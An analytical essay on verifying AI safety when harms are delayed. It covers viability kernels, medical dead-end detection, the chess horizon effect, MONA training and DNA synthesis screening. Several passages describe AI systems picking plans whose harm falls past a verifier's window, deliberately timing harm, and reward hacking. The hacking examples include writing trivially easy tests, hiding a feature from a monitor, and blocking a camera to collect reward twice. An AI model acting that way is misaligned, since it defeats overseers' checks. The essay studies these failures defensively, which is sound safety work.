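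The system can also return home too late to prevent harm. AG EF *home* sets no deadline, and Moldovan and Abbeel's main condition likewise requires only that the system get home eventually, though they mention a stricter version that requires return within a fixed number of steps. Without a deadline, recovering the sample on day 12 counts as a success even if someone caught the infection on day 10.

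Whether the laboratory has returned to *home* depends on what the state includes. If the state lists only stocks and equipment, staff can put every vial back and delete every file, and the laboratory will pass verification as fully restored, even though colleagues still remember the result, copies of the files may exist elsewhere, and any deaths are irreversible. Similarly, an agency can withdraw a bad decision without regaining applicants' trust.

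Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that a robot has left no trace if nobody can distinguish its final state from its starting state. This test would wrongly count an infection as leaving no trace if the infected technician had no symptoms.

Putting more detail into the state would address this, but then almost no action would be reversible. Every experiment uses up reagents and thaws something that will never be quite the same. A rule requiring an exact return to the earlier state would forbid all laboratory work, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore. Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting some states more than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That is reasonable for immediate harms such as a broken vase. For delayed harm, the people giving feedback would have to recognise on day 2 the detail that will matter on day 240, which is much of the prediction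 that requiring reversibility was meant to avoid.

### When a way back is easier to prove

A defender can accept all this and still prefer reversibility, because even when it is inexact or uncertain, it can be easier to verify than every consequence of an action. Checking whether a vial can be recovered by day 8 involves one object and a few people for about a week, while checking whether it will contribute to an outbreak within three years could involve everyone the organism might infect.

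This reply is right when four conditions hold:

- The harm can come only through things that the return would bring back.
- Those things do not multiply, and nobody can copy them in the meantime.
- The operators control the return and have rehearsed it.
- The return finishes before the point of no return.

A sealed vial sent to a partner laboratory may meet all four conditions. Neither a live organism outside its container nor a research result meets the second.

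Recalls can also be less reliable if few vials are likely to be dangerous. Suppose the laboratory sends out 500 vials a year and wants less than a one in ten thousand chance that any of them causes an outbreak. If the operators know nothing about the contents, they have to assume every vial is dangerous, so a recall may fail at most once in five million times. If at most one vial in a thousand is dangerous, and recalls are no more likely to fail for dangerous vials than for others, a recall may fail once in 5,000 times. About 15,000 successful drills in a row would support that figure with 95% confidence, compared with 15 million for the stricter requirement. That is still a lot of drills, but each takes days, and none requires waiting to see whether people fall ill.

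The agency could also rehearse by switching the AI system off for one week every quarter and seeing whether officials keep up with the permits. It would then be observing their ability instead of forecasting it, and because the ability fades slowly, the agency would probably still have time to train more people after a failed drill. But the drill tests only whether officials can take over from that week on, and taking over would not remove a chemical plant that the agency should have refused to approve.

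## Actions that cannot be undone but harm only later

The hardest case for short certificates is an action that makes a later harm unavoidable while every measurement stays normal. Once the effects show, nobody can undo it, and before then nobody has a reason to try. Whether monitoring can help depends on four times:

- the *action*
- the *point of no return*
- *detection*, when someone first has a reading that justifies a response
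- *visible harm*.

Without an early indicator, detection and visible harm happen together, because the first sign of trouble is the harm itself.

### When a warning comes in time

Suppose the AI system approves a step that infects a laboratory worker with a hypothetical disease on day 0. The disease causes no symptoms for 60 days, but the number of people infected doubles every three days from the start. Health authorities can stop it only if they isolate everyone infected before the number of cases reaches about 100 on day 20. Finding and isolating them takes ten days.

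A verifier with a seven-day horizon approves the step, and its certificate is correct because nobody falls ill that week. The worker falls ill on day 60, when about a million people are infected. A response that began that day would finish on day 70, 50 days too late.

Counting from the action, monitoring can prevent the harm only if

detection time + response time ≤ point of no return

Here 60 + 10 is far more than 20. A blood test that revealed the infection by day 10 would be just early enough, because 10 + 10 = 20. The test would only have to show that a worker is infected, not predict an outbreak.

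Detection time lasts until somebody has the result, which may be well after the infection becomes detectable. If the test works from day 8 but the laboratory tests its staff once a week, the result may not come until day 15, and the response would finish on day 25. Tests also miss cases. If each test catches 80% of infections, a single test between day 8 and day 10 misses one in five. Testing on all three days misses fewer than one in a hundred if the errors are independent.

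Climate scientists have a similar formula. *Tipping points too risky to bet against* (Lenton, 2019), as quoted on the website Resilience, defines urgency as τ/T, where τ is the reaction time to an alert and T is the time left to intervene. If the ratio is above 1, "we have lost control". For the infection, a positive test on day 5 gives 10/15, or 0.67, and one on day 10 gives exactly 1. By day 60, there is no time left to intervene.

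If an action becomes irreversible as soon as it is taken, even an instant alarm comes too late, because any response takes time. Only a check before the action can help. Operators can make time for this check by requiring a waiting period between deciding on an action and carrying it out. But reviewers would have to recognise the danger from the plan itself, because there would be no effects to measure yet.

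### Viability kernels

The point of no return has a precise counterpart in viability theory, which researchers usually credit to the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. The *viability kernel*, which generalizes the viable set in the vaccination example, is the set of all states from which some policy can keep the system out of failure forever. A system outside the kernel may not have failed yet, like the car that was too close to the wall to stop. But *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) notes that in a system without randomness, every path from such a state reaches failure within a finite time.

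The kernel is the largest set that a system can stay in safely, so it contains every terminal invariant set. It also accounts for how long a response takes. In the infection example, a response must finish by day 20, but the system leaves the kernel after day 10 if no response has begun.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes how to compute a kernel by trimming:

1. Start with all the states from which some action avoids immediate failure.
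2. Discard every action that leads out of this set.
3. Discard every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Each round in effect lets the verifier look one step further ahead. A verifier with a seven-day horizon has to stop after a few rounds, having discarded only the states from day 53 onwards. It would have to look 49 days ahead to discard day 11, the first day on which it is too late to begin.

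*Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) calls the result of such an early stop the viability kernel "until time k" and notes that it approximates the true kernel from above. This is unsafe because the approximation may include states from which later harm is already unavoidable. A terminal invariant set approximates the kernel from below, so it can err only by excluding safe states.

Computation can also introduce errors. Most numerical methods divide the possible states into a grid, and *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) states that these methods may classify unsafe states as safe on any finite grid. It presents a method that may classify safe states as unsafe, but not the reverse, at any grid resolution.

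The kernel also depends on which responses are available. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) models a lake beside a farm and finds states from which even the most severe control cannot keep the system within its limits. As remedies, it lists relaxing the limits, permitting more effective controls or changing how the system behaves. Similarly, a new drug could move the point of no return for an infection, but a certificate should not depend on a drug that is not yet available.

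A response, like a return policy, must also work under every behaviour the model allows. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) includes this requirement in its definition of the viability kernel for an epidemic.

### Dead ends

*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a similar concept, the *dead end*, as a state from which the system will reach a bad outcome whatever actions it takes. The paper assumes that the system receives a signal when it reaches the bad outcome, but not when it enters the dead end, which may happen much earlier.

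*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a grid game in which the player sees only its own coordinates. Whatever move the player chooses in the dead-end area, it has a 70% chance at each step of moving one square towards a "death gate" and otherwise stays put. If it enters the area seven squares from the gate, it reaches the gate after ten steps on average.

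Two quantities learned from past data help identify dead ends. The first is the highest total reward that any policy can expect when a bad outcome earns −1 and everything else earns 0. This equals minus the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome, so −1 indicates a dead end and −0.3 means that even the best policy carries a 30% risk. The second uses a reward of +1 for a good outcome and serves as a cross-check.

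Neither quantity gives less weight to later outcomes, which matters for delayed harm. With a 1% daily discount, of the kind learning systems often use, an outbreak 240 days away would count for only 9% of its full weight.

The framework also limits how often a policy may take a risky action. If an action leads to a dead end with probability 80%, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. This rule is sensible for exploring a video game, one of the uses Fatemi and colleagues intended in 2019, but in the laboratory it would still permit a 16% chance of entering the dead end at that step.

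### The sepsis study

The 2021 paper applied the method to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, 1,881 of whom died. The records contained 44 variables in four-hour steps and 25 treatment options, combining five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). One neural network summarised each patient's history and two others estimated the two quantities. The researchers trained the networks on three-quarters of the patients and reported results for a separate fifth.

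A patient received a red flag if, at the median of the 25 treatments, the first quantity was at or below −0.25 and the second at or below 0.75. The main results were:

- Up to 48 hours before death, the method identified 2.7% of the patients who died as already in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.
- At 24 hours before death, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.
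- Among patients who died, 32.6% kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

The estimates began to worsen four to eight hours (one or two data steps) before the first flag. Survivors and non-survivors looked similar until then, and the survivors' later improvement suggests that treatment could still help some patients at that stage. The flag may sometimes come before the point of no return, but these records can't show how often.

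A red flag is a much weaker condition than a dead end, because its threshold corresponds to an estimated risk of about 25%. Even with a low false-positive rate, many of the flags can be wrong, because most patients survive. The test group had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If the 48-hour rates applied to all of them, the method would flag about eight patients who died and five who survived, so about five of the thirteen flagged patients would not have reached a point of no return.

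The bigger problem is that calling a state a dead end makes a claim about every possible treatment, while the records contain only the treatments that doctors chose. Outcomes are also a noisy guide to how good those choices were. As *medR* (2026) points out, a robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a severely ill one may die despite the best care.

Some dead ends may result from doctors' decisions. Fatemi and colleagues count the last record of a patient who dies as the moment of death, which may be when staff disconnect life support or the patient asks to stop treatment. They cite clinical notes about moving a patient to "comfort measures only" as confirmation that dead ends exist. That decision could reflect a correct judgment that nothing would work, but it could also be part of why the patient died when they did.

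Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at a second hospital, and they warn against treating even red flags as exact dead ends. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, later used records of 6,188 patients from a newer version of the database. They looked at the average of each treatment's worst outcomes instead of the average of all its outcomes. Warnings came about ten hours earlier on average, and a score for distinguishing patients who died from those who survived rose from 0.66 to 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. But flags came earlier for survivors too. Killian and colleagues make no claims about what caused the deaths, and say that nobody has validated the method thoroughly enough for immediate use.

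Delayed harm also may not show up in the measure doctors are trying to improve. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to train two policies for dosing painkillers and sedatives, one to reduce only pain and the other to also reduce deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Both were associated with less pain, so a problem would not have shown up in pain scores alone. But patients were more likely to die the more closely doctors' doses matched the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.119), and less likely to die the more closely they matched the other policy (−0.316). The policies differed mainly in how they treated patients with many other illnesses. These correlations are a good reason to include later deaths in the objective, but they don't show that the pain-only doses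 caused any deaths.

All these studies had many past deaths to learn from. Nobody has comparable records of laboratory-caused pandemics, or wants them.

### One act or many small ones

Irreversible commitments can arise in different ways. The table compares how three of them might typically go.

| | Publishing dangerous information | Releasing a self-spreading organism | Losing institutional competence |
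|---|---|---|---|
| What commits the future | Usually one act | One release may be enough | Many decisions to rely on the AI system |
| Point of no return | Almost at once, when others have copies | Days or weeks later, when cases outrun the response | Years later, when too few people can train successors |
| Earliest useful sign | A reviewer sees the danger in the draft | An exposed person tests positive | Officials do worse on permits they decide unaided |
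| Last chance to act | Before publication | Before release, or soon after it | While enough capable officials remain |

Publication is easy to detect, but once information is published, it cannot be taken back. It may still be possible to prevent an attack that uses the information, for instance by controlling the necessary materials. The information can therefore become irretrievable long before the harm becomes unavoidable.

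The table's first row describes only a tendency. Ten harmless-looking papers might together provide what one obviously dangerous paper would, and a reviewer who read each separately could reasonably approve them all.

Approving acts separately can allow too much total risk, even when any one act could cause the whole harm. Suppose the verifier applies the limit of one in 10,000 to each of the laboratory's 500 vials a year, instead of to their total risk. If every vial is just within the limit and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes an outbreak is 4.9% a year. Over many years an outbreak becomes almost certain, unless the annual risk shrinks fast enough. If the annual risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk could never exceed 2%.

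Other harms could not result from any single act, and climate change is the clearest case. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of viability theory that allows for randomness to study when it becomes too late to start cutting emissions. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues) calculates that for a 67% chance of staying below 2 degrees of warming in 2100, total emissions from 2015 onwards must not exceed 424 billion tonnes of carbon. In one scenario for the growth of renewable energy, the last year to start acting is 2035.

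Each year, a power station that emits a million tonnes of carbon uses about one part in 424,000 of the carbon budget. A verifier that compared the world with and without that station would find almost no difference in temperature and approve the station. It could approve every other station for the same reason until the budget was gone.

If the verifier were given the budget and kept a running total as part of the state, it could reject the station that would exceed the budget. The agency's case is harder because nobody knows how many decisions can be delegated safely. Suppose that after some number of delegated decisions the officials can no longer recover their skills, and that this number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20,000. The chance that any particular decision makes the loss permanent is then one in 20,000, half the risk limit in Dalrymple's example. A verifier that checks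 each decision separately would approve all 20,000, by which time the officials would certainly be unable to recover their skills.

Applying the limit to the running total would fix this, but the total reaches one in 10,000 after two decisions. The agency would then have to stop delegating or learn more about how many decisions it can delegate before officials can no longer recover. For example, if tests of unaided work showed that officials could still recover after 5,000 delegated decisions, the verifier could safely allow that many.

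The total must also include the contributions of everyone who adds to the same harm. Suppose ten agencies recruit from one small pool of trained officials, and each has its own AI system and its own limit. All ten can stay within their limits while the pool becomes too small to train replacements.

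## Optimisers and the edge of the verification window

In the cases so far, the laboratory's dangerous step could have been plain bad luck. An AI system that searches for the best-scoring plan can do worse than luck. If the verifier blocks plans that cause an outbreak this week and approves plans that cause one in month eight, the search may keep turning up month-eight plans. There are three possible causes:

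- *Indifference.* The AI's objective stops at the end of the window, so later harm makes no difference to a plan's score. The AI neither seeks the harm nor avoids it.
- *Selection.* The verifier removes the plans whose harm appears early. If harmful plans score highly, the best remaining plan is likely to be one whose harm appears late.
- *Deliberate timing.* The AI has aims that reach beyond the window, and it chooses a plan because the harm falls where the verifier does not look.

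Only deliberate timing requires an AI with long-term aims. Selection can happen when someone deletes the spreadsheet rows that failed a check and sorts the rest by score. So even perfect evidence that an AI has no hidden goals would not rule out indifference or selection.

### Ten harmful plans

Suppose the laboratory's AI system ranks 1,000 plans by how much research they would finish. The ten highest-scoring plans are all harmful, and their harm appears after 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 steps. The verifier checks only the first ten steps, so it removes two of these plans, and the AI picks the highest-scoring of the other eight.

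That plan is also harmful, so the check has delayed the harm without making it less likely. The average delay among the candidates rises from 27.5 steps to 32.5. Lengthening the check does not reduce the chance of harm until it reaches 50 steps. A 45-step check removes nine of the ten harmful plans, and the AI takes the one whose harm appears at step 50. A 50-step check removes that plan too, so the AI has to move on to the eleventh, which is harmless.

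The result is very different if harm is unrelated to the score. The table shows the chance that the AI ends up with a harmful plan.

| | No check | 10 steps | 45 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten harmful plans score highest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Harm is unrelated to score | 1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0% |

In the second row, each extra step of checking adds some safety, but most of the protection comes from harmful plans being rare. Rarity protects much less if harmful plans score well and the AI searches widely. Suppose one plan in 1,000 causes harm after the window, and any such plan outscores every harmless one. An AI that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of picking a harmful one. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 plans and to above 99.99% with 10,000.

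A lot depends on whether plans that cause late harm tend to score well. Some do, because caution takes time now and its benefits come later. A plan that skips a quarantine finishes the experiment sooner, and a plan that cancels training gets more permits decided this month. Other late harms bring no early gain. A contaminated reagent, for example, doesn't speed anything up. The second row is the better guide for harms of this kind.

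### The horizon effect in chess

Chess programs had the same problem decades ago. They searched a fixed number of moves ahead and scored the positions they reached. Berliner (1973) named the resulting errors the *horizon effect* in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*.

Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, works through a position in which Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop. Any human player can see at once that the bishop is lost, as ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* remarks. A program that searches three half-moves goes wrong as follows:

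1. It tries retreating the bishop. Black advances a pawn, and after White's next move the program's scoring shows that the bishop will fall.
2. It tries pushing a pawn to attack a knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn, and then White retreats the bishop.
3. The three half-moves are now used up. The bishop looks safe and White has lost only a pawn, so the program prefers this line and pushes the pawn.
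4. On its next turn the bishop is as doomed as before, so the program looks for something else to give up, such as a rook for a bishop.

Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind. Their search selected for lines in which the loss fell beyond the moves it examined, which required no plan to lose later. The delaying moves also lost material, so the final loss was bigger than if the program had given up the bishop at the start.

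Berliner also describes a *positive* horizon effect, in which a program uses an advantage too early. In one position, White can push a pawn immediately and win a knight for it. Making two quiet bishop moves first would guarantee a new queen, but that gain falls outside the program's search of three half-moves. An AI system scored monthly could use the agency's experienced officials in the same way, assigning all their hours to permits and none to training successors.

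An early fix was to extend the chosen line by two half-moves and see whether its advantage lasted. This exposed threats that took one move to carry out but not longer ones, and Berliner concluded that shifting the horizon was not enough. He proposed searching each line until every threat was resolved, or keeping a description of every threat found and checking at the end of the line whether it was still there. Operators of the laboratory could do something similar by giving the verifier a list of open hazards to clear before each renewal, though the list would contain only hazards that somebody had noticed.

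In 1992 Tony Marsland still called the horizon effect an unresolved defect, according to a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki. Chess programs went on to beat the best human players anyway, partly by searching much deeper, so shifting the horizon worked better than Berliner expected. But a chess program has exact rules for calculating what happens further ahead, which a verifier for the laboratory lacks.

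### Running down what is left

Control engineers meet a similar effect when a controller plans over a fixed period. Suppose a controller plans a battery's power sales one day at a time to earn as much as possible. Energy left at midnight adds nothing to that day's earnings, so the best plan sells all of it, even for a penny when tomorrow's price will be thirty. Engineers can fix this by giving the leftover energy a value, or by requiring a minimum charge at midnight, a simple terminal condition.

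Replanning every hour keeps moving the end of the plan later, which often hides the problem, but not when preparation takes longer than the period the plan covers. For example, a laboratory freezer may be due to break down in 30 days, when a replacement part takes three weeks to arrive and the controller plans only one week ahead. The controller will order the part on day 23 and receive it two weeks too late. It gains nothing from the breakdown, so the delay comes purely from its indifference to events beyond the end of its plan.

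### Putting a time limit on the AI's objective

One proposal is to deliberately make an AI indifferent to anything that happens after a fixed date by having it maximise a *time-bounded utility function*, which counts only outcomes up to that date.

Time-bounded utility came up in an online discussion of guaranteed safe AI. A critic worried that a sufficiently cautious system would either do nothing or lock the world into whichever path its specifications rated least harmful. A supporter replied that doing nothing was the most likely failure. To prevent lock-in, the supporter hoped mainly to use an objective that penalises the AI for determining more facts about the future than its task requires, with time-bounded utility as a fail-safe. The critic, who had not thought about time-bounded utility in detail, asked whether it would also give up any guarantee about outcomes after the time limit.

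As with a one-week deployment, the guarantee can still hold if the verifier keeps tracking consequences after the limit, but the critic is right if verification stops when the AI's objective does.

Even with the better arrangement, the time limit keeps the AI from deliberately timing harm only by making it indifferent to what happens later. An AI that gains nothing from year two has no reason to scheme about it, but it also has no reason to protect anything in it. This seems like an improvement, because harm that nobody is trying to arrange should be easier to find, but the verifier then has to provide all of the long-range protection.

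### Checking further ahead than the AI plans

In the example with ten harmful plans, a 50-step check would remove all of them, even if the AI's own objective covered only ten steps. A longer check addresses indifference and selection, but only for harms that appear within it.

For those two causes, it doesn't matter whether the check reaches further ahead than the AI plans. A laboratory system that plans one day at a time can approve a step that leads to an outbreak on day 240. A verifier that checks five days ahead, five times as far as the system plans, still stops 235 days before the outbreak.

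The comparison does matter for deliberate timing, because an AI that never considers anything after step 10 cannot deliberately time a harm for step 60. Operators can rely on this only if they know how far ahead the AI considers consequences. They can't be sure of that from the objective its developers wrote down, because a trained model may have picked up other goals. Longer checks also bring back the loose bounds that made short windows attractive.

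### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Another approach changes what the AI learns to pursue. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training an AI system to maximise only its immediate reward, and adding to that reward an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state s, the AI learns to choose the action a that maximises

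r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead add up all the rewards to the end of the task, so it can teach the AI to take an early step whose only purpose is to set up a later one.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state and rewards but not any later ones. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence later states and rewards.

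They tested this in three environments:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, so it scored well while its code did badly on independent tests. With MONA its measured score was lower and its code was better.
- A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, nationality still influenced the decisions although a monitor found almost no mention of it. With MONA it did not.
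- In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent with a long optimisation horizon learned to obstruct the camera and collect the reward twice. The fully short-sighted agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In each comparison, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether training credited early actions with later rewards. This makes the results fairly convincing about the mechanism, but the two language-model tasks had only two steps each.

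In the grid world, reward hacking became more likely as the optimisation horizon grew. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave good performance without hacking.

The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In one version of the loan task, the approval came from letting a frozen model finish the job and scoring its decision, and the hacking came back. This makes delayed harm harder to handle, because overseers usually learn which approvals were mistakes by waiting to see how things turn out.

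Of the three causes, MONA mainly addresses deliberate timing, by removing the reward for setting up later gains. Farquhar and colleagues say it removes only the incentive from reinforcement learning, so an AI that acquired long-term goals in some other way might still pursue them. The overseer's approval also partly addresses indifference, because it makes the reward reflect future effects, but only those the overseer foresees. MONA also weakens selection, because a plan gets no reward for working in ways the overseer doesn't understand.

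MONA does not prevent undesired single steps that earn a high reward. The laboratory's step on day 2 could easily be one of these, because it will earn a reward under MONA if it looks useful to the overseer and the overseer doesn't foresee its consequences in month eight. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately. This is also good advice for verification windows, but a small step can have consequences that last for years.

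MONA also reduces performance, because the AI won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer cannot recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues meant it for much more capable systems, not for those of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and correct.

Later work suggests that building the overseer may be the hard part. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed the original contrast using the data released with the grid world, then replaced the exact approval with models that had to learn what to approve.

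| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because these agents may not have trained long enough to learn to cheat. Heath trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and attributes their poor performance to too little training.

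### Varying the window

Operators could also vary how far ahead the verifier looks, so the window has no fixed edge. Suppose the verifier checks 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 steps ahead, chosen at random for each decision, for an average of 30. A fixed 30-step check would remove six of the ten harmful plans from before, and the AI would always take one of the other four. The varying check would look 50 steps ahead for one decision in five and remove all ten plans, so the chance of a harmful choice would fall from 100% to 80%.

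That is a small improvement for a single decision. The bigger benefit may be that long checks reveal what the AI has been proposing. If it makes one such decision a week, there is an 89% chance of at least one 50-step check within ten weeks. Operators who see ten top-ranked plans fail that check should stop the system, but on average four harmful plans would already have gone through.

Varying the window therefore helps somewhat against selection, and a harm deliberately timed for step 35 is no longer certain to pass. It does very little about indifference, because it gives the AI no reason to care about later harm. For all three causes, the checks still miss harm that appears after the longest window. Operators also have to treat a refusal as final. A plan with harm at step 15 passes only one check in five, but if operators drew a new window each time the AI proposed it, it would have an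 89% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

### Requiring a unique answer

The last remedy takes away the AI's freedom to choose. Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the verifier should demand a proof that a solution is the *only* correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit of information. If this is too strict, the operators could instead limit the information in the AI's choice. An AI free to pick any of eight acceptable plans conveys up to three bits, since 2³ = 8.

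This addresses deliberate timing, because an AI that cannot choose between plans cannot choose one for its late effects. It could still decline in order to influence what people do next, but that influence would be crude.

It does not address selection. The simplest way to make an answer unique is to ask for the highest-scoring plan that passes the check. In the example above, only one plan fits that description, and it is harmful. A perfectly obedient AI would return that plan, and so would a process that used no AI. Indifference also remains, because a specification that ignores everything after the window does so however many solutions there are.

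Requiring uniqueness might also rule out most useful work. Many laboratory schedules, for instance, would be equally good. Operators could break ties with a fixed rule, such as taking the first schedule in alphabetical order, but they would then have to prove that no earlier schedule qualifies, which may be much harder than checking one schedule. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work allows proofs of both soundness and uniqueness, and Ammann's post gives no estimate.

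The bits also add up over repeated use. If the AI answers or declines on each of 500 shipments a year, it conveys up to 500 bits. Another commenter concluded that operators would have to limit uses, with different limits for different periods, because 1,000 hostile bits in a minute would be more dangerous to people than the same number spread over a year. The commenter added that nobody yet knows what the limits should be.

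## Specifying early signs instead of distant harms

A verifier that checks one week ahead will not find an outbreak on day 240. It may find something that happens this week and without which the outbreak could not happen. Operators can therefore forbid a *precursor*, an observable early condition on the causal path to a later harm, instead of the harm itself. They would have to:

1. trace the routes by which the AI system's actions could lead to the harm
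2. find a condition that every route passes through
3. write a specification that forbids this condition within the window
4. argue separately that the harm is very unlikely without it.

Engineers already do this kind of tracing with *fault trees*, diagrams that start from a failure and branch back to the events that could cause it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention them as a standard way to calculate failure rates.

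The laboratory's sealed-storage rule covers an organism that leaves in a shipment, in the waste or in an infected worker, but not a published result that someone elsewhere uses to make the organism. The operators could also require reviewers to read every result before publication, but they would then have two conditions to verify and would still have to ask whether they had missed another route.

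### The bound

Harm happens either with the precursor or without it, and harm with the precursor cannot be more likely than the precursor alone. So

P(harm) ≤ P(precursor occurs) + P(harm without the precursor)

The last quantity, which could be called the *bypass probability*, is the chance that the harm happens without the precursor ever occurring. A short-horizon verifier can bound the chance of the precursor but not the bypass probability, because the latter covers the whole delay before the harm and every unlisted route to it.

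Suppose the verifier proves that the precursor has at most a one in a million chance of occurring, and experts estimate the bypass probability at one in a thousand. The bound is the sum of the two, 0.001001, which is about ten times the limit in Dalrymple's example. Proving that the precursor never occurs would lower the bound only to 0.001. Halving the bypass probability would lower it by 0.0005, a reduction 500 times as large.

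If the one-in-a-million figure applies to each weekly certificate, a year of renewals allows a 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of the precursor. The bypass probability over the following three years would then have to be below about one in 21,000 to keep the total within one in 10,000.

We sometimes have good reason to think the bypass probability is low, as with the 45-degree rule that protects the tank's seal. But people disagree about whether anyone can do the long-range reasoning needed for pathogens.

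### A checkpoint at DNA synthesis

Biologists can order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence as a text file, or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. Someone who wants to build a virus from scratch needs the DNA first, so making a dangerous sequence is a natural precursor to forbid. A gatekeeper can check the text before the molecule exists. Concern about this goes back at least to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

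Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposes that a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences. A synthesis machine would make a sequence only if it carried the board's digital signature, and a secure chip would delete its keys if anyone tampered with it. The proof would cover the signature check and tamper protection, not the biological effects of the sequences. Omohundro says he never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe for people.

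*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a biological test for whether a virus can enter human cells. The test would pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair in a tiny patch of membrane. Because this would also flag many useful sequences, Ammann proposes that researchers stockpile antibodies against each flagged protein, gatekeepers refuse to synthesise flagged proteins for which no antibody is possible, and health authorities watch for the rest through large-scale genetic sampling.

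Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", noting that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. This is a poor objection to Omohundro's list, which doesn't require the machine to have such knowledge, but a serious one to Ammann's test. If biologists have missed a surface protein, or a way of entering a cell that needs none of the known proteins, the test could pass a dangerous virus.

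Dickson also objects that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a physical machine is the one described in the proof, and this objection applies directly to Omohundro's lock. Dickson thinks guaranteeing the match would require intensive and continuous physical inspection. Ammann hopes that cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware would replace much of that inspection.

| | What it would guarantee | Useful work it would block | What it would leave open |
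|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro's permitted list | The machine makes only sequences that the board has signed | Anything new, until the board has reviewed it | The board's mistakes, and machines without the lock |
| Ammann's cell-entry test | The virus cannot enter a human cell, if the model omits nothing | Some gene therapies and other drugs | Toxins, and diseases of crops and livestock |
| Comparison with known threats | Nothing, though suppliers would catch more dangerous orders | Little, apart from delays and false alarms | Threats that resemble nothing on the list |

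Omohundro's guarantee looks the most achievable but is the least informative, since nearly all the safety would come from the board. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 *nucleotides*, the units of DNA. A board could approve only a tiny fraction of them, but much of a research laboratory's work is making sequences that nobody has made before.

### Screening rules in late 2026

Real suppliers mostly use the method in the last row. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that most systems compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and that companies take part largely on trust.

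The United States replaced its 2024 screening framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, which applies to anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research. They may buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. Apart from limited offline use, a benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. This rule is close to Omohundro's gatekeeper, except that it blocks sequences listed as dangerous instead of permitting only those listed as safe.

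The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, and a later administration could revise it. Two bills in Congress could go further. One would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene-synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking for a legal requirement. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that access to the American market may spread screening further than diplomacy would.

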